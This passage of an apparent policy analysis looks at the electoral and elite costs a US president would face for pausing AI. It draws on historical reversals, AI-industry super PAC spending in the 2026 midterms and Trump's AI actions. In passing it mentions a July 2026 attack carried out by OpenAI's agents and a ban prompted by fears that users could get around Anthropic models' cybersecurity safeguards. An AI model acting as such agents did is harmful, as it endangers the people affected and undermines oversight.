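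That doesn't mean Merkel lost the state because of the reversal. The voters who switched to the Greens could have been angry about the longer reactor lives, the sudden change of policy, or another issue, such as a disputed railway project in Stuttgart. Politicians from the losing parties blamed nuclear power. Merkel said the debate about Fukushima had led to the defeat, and the leader of the Free Democrats told the Associated Press (2011) that the election had been "a vote on the future of nuclear power". They had some incentive to blame a disaster in Japan rather than their own lack of credibility.

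The result in Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted on the same day, suggests that voters in Baden-Württemberg were angry at a pro-nuclear state government more than they wanted to punish Merkel for changing her mind. Voters in Rhineland-Palatinate had watched the same national reversal, yet the CDU made small gains there, the Associated Press reported. The CDU was in opposition in that state, which had no working reactor. In Baden-Württemberg it was in government, and the state had four nuclear plants and had agreed to buy a share of the company that ran them, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state*.

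Turnout rose by nearly 13 percentage points, and the CDU won more votes than in 2006 even though its share fell. Its share therefore fell partly because its opponents attracted people who had previously not voted.

The Greens, who had always opposed nuclear power, gained most from the disaster. A Forsa poll published on 6 April put them at 28% nationally, up seven points, and Merkel's conservatives at 30%, down three, according to AFP's *German Greens hit record poll high* (2011). The Social Democrats, who had legislated the first phase-out with the Greens, fell two points. Voters may reward the party most closely associated with a policy and give little credit to parties that support it less prominently or adopt it later. Governor Abbott had a similar difficulty in Texas in 2026.

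Meyer and Schoen (2017), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, try most carefully to separate the effect of Merkel's reversal on nuclear power from the effect of the Fukushima disaster itself. They expected that the reversal could prevent the governing parties from losing votes but couldn't win them extra ones. In their surveys, voters became more sceptical of nuclear power after Fukushima, especially supporters of the governing parties. If Merkel had kept her policy of running reactors for longer, she would have been defending it against many of her own voters.

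The figures for CDU supporters are rough but consistent with that danger. In an appendix, Meyer and Schoen measure which party was closest to each supporter's view on nuclear power. The CDU was closest, or tied for closest, for 67% in the summer of 2010, 54% in March 2011 and 58% in May and June 2011. The rise after March may be due to chance, because the March sample included only 68 supporters.

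That summer, parliament voted to close eight reactors permanently, including one that had been out of service before the moratorium, and to shut the other nine by 2022. In the federal election of September 2013, Merkel's conservatives won 41.5% of the vote, up from 33.8% in 2009, and the Greens won 8.4%. By then all the main parties supported the phase-out, so it gave voters no reason to choose one over another, and the euro crisis had become more important to them. The result therefore doesn't show that voters rewarded Merkel for the phase-out.

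Merkel's reversal probably benefited her by removing an issue that had been helping her opponents. In March 2011, voters doubted her motives and her party lost a state, but two and a half years later the reversal doesn't seem to have hurt her. A leader who stepped back from AI might likewise face a bad few months and then voter indifference, if the next election was far enough away.

### The American supersonic airliner

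The United States has given up a technology race while its rivals continued. In June 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde, President Kennedy announced that the government would help develop a supersonic airliner. The Soviet Union was developing its own, the Tupolev Tu-144. Boeing won the contract to design the American aircraft, but opponents objected to the cost to taxpayers, the sonic boom and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. In 1969, President Nixon decided to continue the program, arguing that the United States should keep leading the world in air transport.

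Congress disagreed and voted to end the funding in March 1971, narrowly in the House and by 51 votes to 46 in the Senate. Supporters in the House tried to revive the programme in May, but the Senate refused.

There is little sign that voters punished anyone for the decision in a national election. Nixon won 49 states in 1972, including Washington, where Boeing was based and had laid off tens of thousands of workers. Democrats kept both houses of Congress. William Proxmire, the Wisconsin Democrat who led the Senate opposition, easily won re-election in 1976.

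Nixon kept his commitment to the airliner until Congress overruled him, so its supporters had no reason to blame him, and its opponents had already got their way. Hundreds of members of Congress shared responsibility for the decision, and most of them represented districts that did not build aircraft. If Congress limited AI over a president's objections, both the president and Congress might escape punishment from voters in the same way.

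The votes in Congress don't show what most Americans thought of the airliner or how much they cared. The lack of punishment might mean that the public supported the cancellation, or that few people outside the aircraft industry thought about it when they voted.

Later events also helped the members who had voted to stop. Only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. If Concorde had replaced Boeing's jets on the world's main routes, opponents could have regularly used the 1971 vote against those members at elections. The political damage from an AI pause may similarly depend on whether a rival's systems turn out to be very profitable or militarily decisive.

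### Four differences between the cases

| | Nuclear freeze | German nuclear power | Supersonic airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public majority | 72% for a mutual halt | Nuclear power unpopular, more so after Fukushima | Unclear |
| Salience | High in 1982, not decisive in 1984 | Very high in March 2011, low by 2013 | Probably low outside the aircraft industry |
| Rival | Would also have had to stop | No comparable race | Continued |
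| Triggering event | No single event | Fukushima | No single event |
| What the leader did | Opposed the freeze, later negotiated cuts | Reversed own policy | Opposed the cancellation |
| Next national election | Won 49 states | Party's share rose from 33.8% to 41.5% | Won 49 states |

How quickly a government moved seems to have depended most on whether there was a triggering event. The nuclear freeze had larger majorities in polls than almost any AI pause has had, and years of organised support, but Reagan never agreed to it. Merkel changed course within days of the Fukushima accident, which voters had seen on television. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has not had a comparable effect, perhaps because it was hard to picture and most members of the public in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of it.

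The Fukushima accident gave Merkel a good reason to reverse her position on nuclear power, but the reversal looked opportunistic because a state election followed 16 days after the accident. A leader who waits for an AI accident before slowing development would have a more convincing reason than one who acts on forecasts, but might share the blame for the accident.

The effect of having a rival is harder to judge from these cases. The freeze campaigners proposed a mutual freeze because they expected it to win more support. Germany gave up a source of electricity rather than a lead over an enemy. The airliner is the only case in which a country stopped while its competitors continued, and they were competing for airline customers rather than military power.

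So none of the three leaders promised leadership in a technology and then voluntarily withdrew while a military rival carried on, as an American president would by pausing AI alone. Merkel reversed her position, but she wasn't in a technology race. Nixon lost one, but he hadn't changed his position. Using the two cases together to predict how voters would treat the president would assume that they punish inconsistency no more harshly when a rival moves ahead. An opponent who accused the president of surrender would try to link the reversal to the rival's gain.

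All three leaders won their next national election, but this is only weak evidence that their decisions didn't hurt their chances. If leaders in office normally have a two-in-three chance of winning, and the decisions had no effect, all three would win about 30% of the time. If the decisions had cut each leader's chance to one in two, all three would still win 12.5% of the time. Three wins are therefore only about 2.4 times as likely if the decisions had no effect as if they did that much harm.

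Even that is too generous, because people choose famous cases after learning how they ended, and leaders tend to retreat when they expect to survive it. Three other cases could have given the opposite impression. Merkel's case still disproves the claim that reversing a major technology policy must end a leader's career. It can't show how often leaders would survive such a reversal, or whether Merkel would have won a federal election held in April 2011.

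## Industry donors, investors and executives as an audience

Members of Congress seem to have escaped punishment for cancelling the supersonic airliner, but the AI industry is better prepared for a vote against it. Before the 2026 midterms, some of its richest investors and executives set up a fund to elect candidates who favour light regulation and defeat those who don't.

In principle, donors could punish restraint more reliably than voters, who have many concerns and only one vote each, because a donor can follow a single issue for years and spend millions in the few races where it matters. Donors would mostly be reacting to the policy, though, since any money an investor lost in a pause would be lost whether or not the leader had promised to win the AI race.

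### Leading the Future and the crypto model

The fund, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It has one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission) and a related non-profit, Build American AI, which can run advertisements on issues without naming its donors.

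The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026). Its main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million for that period, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), so the larger figure must include money raised by affiliates and perhaps pledges. The committee had received $125.79 million by 29 October 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026).

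Most of the money came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave $25 million. Truthdig puts the gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and the firm at $100 million, but Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) puts them at $50 million. The higher figure fits the committee's total better, since the lower one would leave about $50 million to come from much smaller donors.

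The network wants one national set of AI rules in place of state laws, and it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 against the industry's opponents and for its allies in both parties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the plan was to run ads about whatever voters cared about, even if the ads never mentioned AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

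This method works best when voters don't care about the donor's issue. A candidate attacked by the crypto industry gains little by explaining why, because few voters own cryptocurrency or have a view on how to regulate it. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that AI was different because public anger about it was already growing. A candidate attacked by the AI industry could therefore advertise the fact.

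Even the crypto industry's political spending has had limited results. Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* reports that crypto groups spent over $10 million in Illinois against Juliana Stratton, who was still running for the Senate in the autumn. In September 2026, a deregulation bill the industry badly wanted failed to advance in the Senate, 49 votes to 50.

### Public First and Anthropic

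A second network, Public First, formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. According to HR NEWS, Public First seeks transparency requirements for companies building the most capable systems, export controls on advanced chips, and freedom for states to pass their own AI laws.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gave the network's non-profit arm $20 million in February 2026. The non-profit has since raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic reportedly barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections. The condition may have made little practical difference, because the group could use Anthropic's money for research and lobbying and other donors' money for campaigns.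 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million himself.

A legislator who supports AI regulation may gain one industry donor while losing another. But Public First's published aims don't include a pause, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. A leader who halted frontier development therefore could not assume that Public First's donors would help.

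### How much each side spent

Published totals for the two sides differ by tens of millions of dollars. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal filings for The Intercept, provides the count for the primaries. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's count, and ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, reports Politico's.

| Count | What it covers | Industry side ($m) | Pro-regulation side ($m) |
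|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Two main networks, primaries | 50.7 for both together | – |
| Sledge | Two main networks, general election to 26 October | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| CNBC, in UA.News | Primaries | 26 | 32.1 |
| CNBC, in UA.News | General election to 20 October | 8 | 6.9 |
| Politico, in ynet | Midterms | 27.9 | 44.4 |
| NDTV Profit | Midterms, published after the election | At least 54 | Over 63 |

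The counts differ partly because Sledge covered the two main networks, while CNBC seems to have included other supporters of regulation. One of these may be Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that launched in June to oppose candidates backed by the AI industry. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives TechCrunch's figure of $27.38 million for Leading the Future's spending on primaries. Subtracting this from Sledge's total leaves about $23 million for Public First, $9 million less than CNBC found for the whole pro-regulation side.

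Politico's $27.9 million total for industry spending is close to what Leading the Future spent on primaries alone, so it probably leaves out most of the later spending. NDTV Profit's totals are higher, perhaps because they include issue advertising, which other counts leave out. Build American AI spent over $5 million on advertisements about data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas that endorsed no candidate. Public First's figure is self-reported.

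Despite these differences, supporters of regulation spent more than the industry side in every count that covers both sides for the whole campaign. This suggests that a politician who favours restraint may have financial backing against the industry's spending.

Both networks also spent far less after the primaries. HR NEWS reports that only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races, although Leading the Future's network still had $34 million left in late October. Sledge attributes the drop to the public's dislike of data centres and AI. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) says primaries are also easier to influence, because fewer people vote and the parties' own super PACs rarely spend much in them. That is probably not the only reason for the drop, since Leading the Future's network had millions left to spend.

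### Alex Bores and other targets

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. As a member of the New York State Assembly, he had written the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents. The network spent about $8 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, which he lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

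Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the industry can punish support for regulation. Lasher, who beat him, had co-sponsored Bores's AI law without attracting the same attacks (WYSU, 2026), and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI agenda (Fortune, 2026). The industry kept Bores out of Congress but did not gain a vote against regulation.

Pro-regulation groups also spent more to help Bores than the industry spent to stop him. Estimates of their spending range from about $13 million for the Public First network to $19 million for all such groups. Lasher had other advantages, including endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million from a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The margin was four points, so the attacks could have decided the race, but Bores could also have done worse without the publicity they gave him. He was far from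 the front of the field when the network named him.

Leading the Future also departed from the crypto model when it attacked Bores. It said in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", which showed voters that the AI industry was paying to defeat someone who wanted to regulate it. An attack on an unrelated subject might have hurt him more.

Two other state legislators known for AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Politicians can also face spending from the opposite direction. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against the California congressman Jimmy Gomez, who lost to a challenger it supported.

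Leading the Future has a better overall record than Public First. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First had backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 had won. But Leading the Future gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats. If 41 of its candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its money, and the other seven each had a 20% chance, about 41 would be expected to win anyway.

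Leading the Future lost its riskier bets. It and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million to help Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Two Republican House candidates whom the network supported with more than $500,000 each, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost. Because it was a very bad year for Republicans, these defeats aren't evidence that AI money hurt the candidates, but a few million dollars wasn't enough to protect a candidate from the national swing.

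### Legislators who never became targets

If the threat of industry spending works, most legislators will avoid angering the industry and never become targets. The races in which the industry spent money therefore can't show how many bills it prevented.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports a possible sign of success. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering weakening the RAISE Act shortly after the first advertisements against Bores. The network had just spent $118,350 on those advertisements, so if they influenced her, deterrence was very cheap. But the timing could be a coincidence, and companies were presumably lobbying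 her in private too.

By the autumn, many candidates seemed more afraid of being associated with the industry than of opposing it. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and state governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. One advertisement attacked Buckhout for accepting the support of an AI super PAC. The group argues, fairly, that campaigns test their messages carefully before paying to broadcast them, but a message can be effective without AI being the part that persuades people. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, reported by Arab48 (2026), about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI-linked committees. As with earlier questions of this kind, the answers probably exaggerate how many votes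 would change.

Candidates who accepted the industry's help didn't always support its policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. He came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed, and he still won. This is the closest case here to a politician disappointing industry donors after benefiting from their money. The donors could not recover what they had spent, but they could still oppose him at a later election.

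The industry can block a law without defeating many politicians. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 sympathetic senators can stop it. Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quotes a New York Times analysis that found the two networks had tried to win favour with likely leaders of the next Congress. But the industry did much worse when it wanted Congress to act. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 against a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years.

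The legal form of a retreat therefore matters. If a president needed a new law to pause AI, a minority of senators whom donors had helped could block it. A president who could act by executive order would avoid that obstacle, and donors would have to rely on the courts, a later Congress or the next election to undo the pause.

Donors could also withdraw money from the president's own causes. According to a Public Citizen analysis cited by Truthout, AI executives who met Trump in late September had together given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects. That is almost twice NDTV Profit's total for the two networks. But the industry also needs permits, contracts and favourable export rules, so it has reason to be careful about punishing a president. When Leading the Future hired a Democratic strategist in 2025, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it a "slap in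 the face", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

### Investors and the economy

Investors can react to a pause within minutes, without organising a campaign or waiting for an election. By the end of 2025, AI was a major driver of the American stock market, and the chipmaker Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Weigel reports that David Sacks, then Trump's technology adviser, warned in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. Brookings expects that slower data centre construction could seriously affect technology companies' business models.

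How far share prices fell would depend on how much profit investors expected to lose. A share is worth roughly the profits investors expect from it, with later profits counting for less. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, a pause that delayed all of a company's profits by one year would lower its value by about 9%, and a three-year delay would lower it by about 25%. If only half of the company's value depended on new models, the falls would be half as large. The company would also save some of the cost of training those models. But if investors expected a foreign rival to take the market permanently, the loss could be far greater than from the delay alone.

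The effect on economic growth would also be smaller than the amount of cancelled spending, because some of the equipment is imported. If companies cancelled $100 billion of data centre construction, including $60 billion of imported equipment, American output would fall directly by $40 billion. It could fall further if construction workers lost their jobs or people spent less because their savings had shrunk.

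The market reaction to one company's pause would be a poor guide to the reaction to a national one. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so neither had a public share price that could fall. If one of them paused, its suppliers' shares might barely move, because investors could expect a competitor to take its customers and buy the chips instead. No competitor could do that if a government stopped every laboratory. Researchers could estimate the reaction to a national pause by comparing the shares of AI suppliers with the rest of the market in the hours after an unexpected government announcement. If investors had anticipated the announcement, much of the fall would have happened earlier.

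Investors matter to a leader partly because their losses can also hurt voters. Voters care more about the economy than about AI, so a leader who follows public opinion and pauses AI could still lose the support of people who wanted the pause if their pensions shrink or they lose their jobs.

Breaking a promise to lead in AI could add to the economic damage of a pause. Companies may build extra data centres because of the promise, and a pause would then leave more of them idle. Investors may also doubt the government's next promise and demand higher returns before funding its other projects. These added losses would be audience costs because, unlike the other losses from a pause, they would not occur without the promise.

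### Executives and employees who want a slower pace

Some people inside the industry have asked for restraint. Employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call for a slower pace, in July 2026. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI also backed SB 813, a California AI bill, although the super PAC funded by OpenAI's president wants national rules to replace state laws.

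Employees had a more visible effect on that super PAC than most politicians did. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but withdrew in September. In an internal message, he wrote that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. Emarat Al Youm (2026) describes leaked messages, first published by Semafor, in which staff warned that his support was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive researchers to Anthropic, a rival with a stricter position on safety. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

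Brockman's withdrawal resembles a reverse audience cost, because he abandoned a commitment that was unpopular with people he depended on. Nobody measured his standing among employees before and after, so it isn't clear whether he gained their approval or only avoided further anger.

There is a good case that the industry's concern about AI is sincere. Reuters notes that federal requirements could reduce companies' profits by delaying new models or forcing changes to them. Employees who own shares would bear some of that loss. Anthropic was already funding a campaign for stricter rules by February 2026, months before the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

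But both companies also have commercial reasons to support rules. Anthropic presents itself as more careful than its competitors, and regulation could force them to pay for precautions that Anthropic already takes. Rules with a high fixed cost also favour large companies. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion but 10% for one earning $100 million. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, limited this advantage by applying only to companies with revenue above $100 million.

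A company that is ahead may also welcome a general slowdown that preserves its lead, and one that is about to sell shares may want to reassure the public. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused some industry leaders of paying "lip service" to regulation because they knew what the public thought. Given Brockman's donation, that criticism fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, whose spending matches its public position.

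Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands helps show how much each move reveals about a company's motives. A company that calls for every company to slow down gives up almost nothing until the others agree. Anthropic's $40 million was a sunk cost, so it is better evidence that the company wanted regulation, but either a worried company or a self-interested one could have had reason to spend it. Support for a rule that hurt a company more than its rivals would be harder to explain as self-interest, particularly if the company kept supporting the rule after selling shares.

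A leader considering a pause could use the executives' support whatever their motives, because the executives have expert knowledge, and in the 2014 experiment an explanation backed by experts turned a penalty into a gain. However, the experts in that scenario had no stake in the outcome, and the executives' warnings did little to persuade conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. Independent scientists might therefore be more convincing.

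The executives' support might also be hard to keep. A laboratory that favoured a slower pace while it was ahead could reverse its position if a competitor overtook it, and its new shareholders could object to the delay. Other parts of the industry have not joined the call for a slower pace. Leading the Future says it will spend again in the 2028 elections, and Meta announced $65 million for two super PACs focused on state politics. A president who slowed AI with Amodei's and Altman's approval could still face a well-funded campaign from investors and companies that wanted development to continue.

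## Security officials, party elites and the president

Donors can fund an opponent's campaign, but officials, generals and legislators can hurt a leader more directly by refusing to cooperate, resigning in protest or telling voters that a policy is dangerous. All of these groups belong to a leader's elite audience, the people other than ordinary voters whose support the leader needs. If they care more than voters do about staying ahead of China, a leader who slows AI could be hurt politically in ways that public polls don't measure.

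### Whom leaders answer to

In *The Insiders' Game* (2024), the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues that elites constrain American presidents' decisions about war more than the public does. She concentrates on presidential advisers, legislators and military leaders. Voters follow most foreign policy only loosely, and they often learn of a problem when these elites disagree in public. A president therefore bargains with the elites, for instance by giving them a say in the policy or something they want on another issue. If the bargain holds, a president can fight a war that most voters oppose.

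Saunders thinks this bargaining tends to favour hawks. A dovish president has to worry about looking weak and may accept some military action to keep hawkish officials' support. A president with a record of criticising the AI industry might similarly have to promise the Pentagon more money for military AI before announcing a pause. A president who had always promoted the industry could probably offer less.

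Jessica Weeks applied the idea of audience costs to dictatorships in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). In her account, an autocrat faces these costs for backing down if other members of the regime disapprove of the retreat and can coordinate to remove the leader, and if foreign governments can see this risk. One-party states usually meet these conditions. Regimes built around one man usually don't, because he controls appointments and the secret police, and anyone who organises against him risks prison or death. Weeks found that threats from most kinds of autocracy were about as credible as threats from democracies, with personal dictatorships among the exceptions.

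Public opinion still affects elected politicians. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo presented members of the Israeli parliament with a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when told that the public supported it, and they expected serious political damage from going against the public. In separate experiments, Israeli and American citizens chose between parties or candidates with randomly varied positions. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic policy did.

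Voters can therefore influence policy either because sitting politicians respond to them or because voters elect somebody else. One can happen without the other, as may have been the case in the United States in November 2026.

### Misjudging what voters want

The Israeli experiment told politicians what the public thought, but politicians usually have to estimate public opinion themselves, and they often get it wrong. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared 3,765 American state politicians' estimates of their constituents' opinions on nine issues with what those constituents actually thought. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it by more. One likely reason is that Republican citizens had been contacting legislators more often.

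Senior staff in Congress make similar mistakes, according to *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had more distorted views of what constituents wanted. *The People Think What I Think* (2024), by Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira, examined unelected elites such as lobbyists and civil servants. It found errors in both directions, because these elites tended to assume that the public shared their own opinions.

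There seems to be no equivalent study of AI restraint. The existing research suggests that an official who believes America must win the AI race will probably think voters agree. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that well-paid professionals care less than others about AI safety suggests the same. But politicians who hear mainly from organised opponents of data centres could overestimate the demand for a slowdown. Legislators may also have no settled view to project onto voters. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, says that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on as new models appeared.

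A study of AI would need to ask legislators to estimate both how many of their constituents want a pause and how many would change their vote over one. A politician could be right that two-thirds of constituents favour a pause and still misjudge how many would change their vote, which matters more for re-election.

### Trump's words and actions

President Trump has consistently insisted that America must win the AI race, while agreeing to several small steps towards restraint. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). The next day, he called fears about AI "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield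 to an AI slowdown*). He also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the technology and said he was a sufficient guardrail himself, according to Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but neither leader promised to slow down AI development.

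On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. It asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

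The accord sets no limit on how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it. It allows that governments might later turn its steps into law (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

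Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend federal action. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). By mid-October the force had told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

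Then the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Three days after the election, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence and that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the wealth it brings (Hindustan Times, *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*). On 19 November, he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

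On the same day, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the details are unclear. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

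On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

Trump could take all these steps without withdrawing his promise that America would lead. He could oppose "globalist" rules while discussing guardrails with Xi, because an agreement between two presidents is easy to describe as a deal between winners. Snyder and Borghard describe this kind of loophole in threats of war. Since Trump hasn't made an open retreat, his conduct can't show how voters would react to one.

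### What the election did and didn't change

What Trump said about AI did not obviously change after the election. This is some evidence that a public majority for restraint cannot quickly change a president's position, but it is weaker than it looks because AI probably had little influence on the national result. Trump could have correctly concluded from the results that voters were angry about corruption and prices.

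His actions are harder to interpret than his statements. He signed the accord five weeks before the election, so he may have wanted to reassure voters. But the administration set deadlines after the election, when it could have let the accord lapse, which suggests that this wasn't his only reason. The accord may now serve to head off legislation. The incoming Democratic majority plans bills on independent safety assessments, electricity costs and liability for harm, and companies that already have auditors can argue that they don't need a law.

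Voters may therefore have affected policy by choosing a new Congress rather than by persuading the president. But Congress's power is limited, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. An AI law would need either his consent or many Republican votes.

Several other explanations fit his conduct:

- **Conviction.** Trump has held roughly the same position since January 2025, when he revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight. A 2025 plan and a June 2026 order followed the same approach, and the second left companies to decide whether the government should review their new models. Basu reports that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.
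- **Donors and advisers.** AI executives have given heavily to his causes, but some of the best-known executives wanted a slower pace, and he mocked them. If donors influenced him, they were probably investors and chipmakers. The White House chose Huang, Marc Andreessen and others for an advisory group (HotNews.ro's *Mișcare în forță a democraților după alegerile din SUA*), and none of the members it names is among the five executives whom Garekar lists as supporting a slowdown.
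- **The economy.** Trump believes AI drives growth. Two days after the election, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%, as investors worried that Democrats would slow AI down (NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026)). Trump blamed the Democrats and told people that their pension savings had dropped, according to The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*.
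- **No further election.** The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters can no longer remove him. This can't be the whole explanation, because he took the same position before the midterms, when his party still had seats to lose.

The market fall supports the economic explanation. Nvidia fell 9.3%, about 5 points more than the S&P 500. By the previous section's arithmetic, delaying all of a company's profits by a little over six months would cause roughly the same extra fall. Investors may also have been reacting to other Democratic policies, and they were expecting a few bills, not a pause. Still, a president who watched share prices would have seen an immediate cost of restraint and no immediate benefit.

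Misjudged public opinion is a less likely explanation after November than before. In September, Trump could have believed that only "negative forces" wanted limits. By the time he spoke in Shenzhen, the local votes on data centres had shown that support for limits was wider than that.

These explanations make different predictions for the rest of his term.

| If this explains Trump's position | He should change it when |
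|---|---|
| Conviction | Evidence convinces him that racing endangers America's lead or his legacy |
| Donors and advisers | Investors and chipmakers start to favour restraint |
| The economy | AI shares fall anyway, or an AI accident does more economic damage than rules would |
| No further election | Never because of voters, though Republicans running in 2028 should move away from him |

In June 2026, the Trump administration banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for about two weeks because officials feared that users could get around their cybersecurity protections. It used export control law because no AI safety law was available. The ban shows that the administration was willing to act against a frontier company when it saw a security danger, though hostility towards Anthropic may have made that easier. The ban was too narrow and short to test how Trump's supporters would react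 to a general pause.

### The security case for racing

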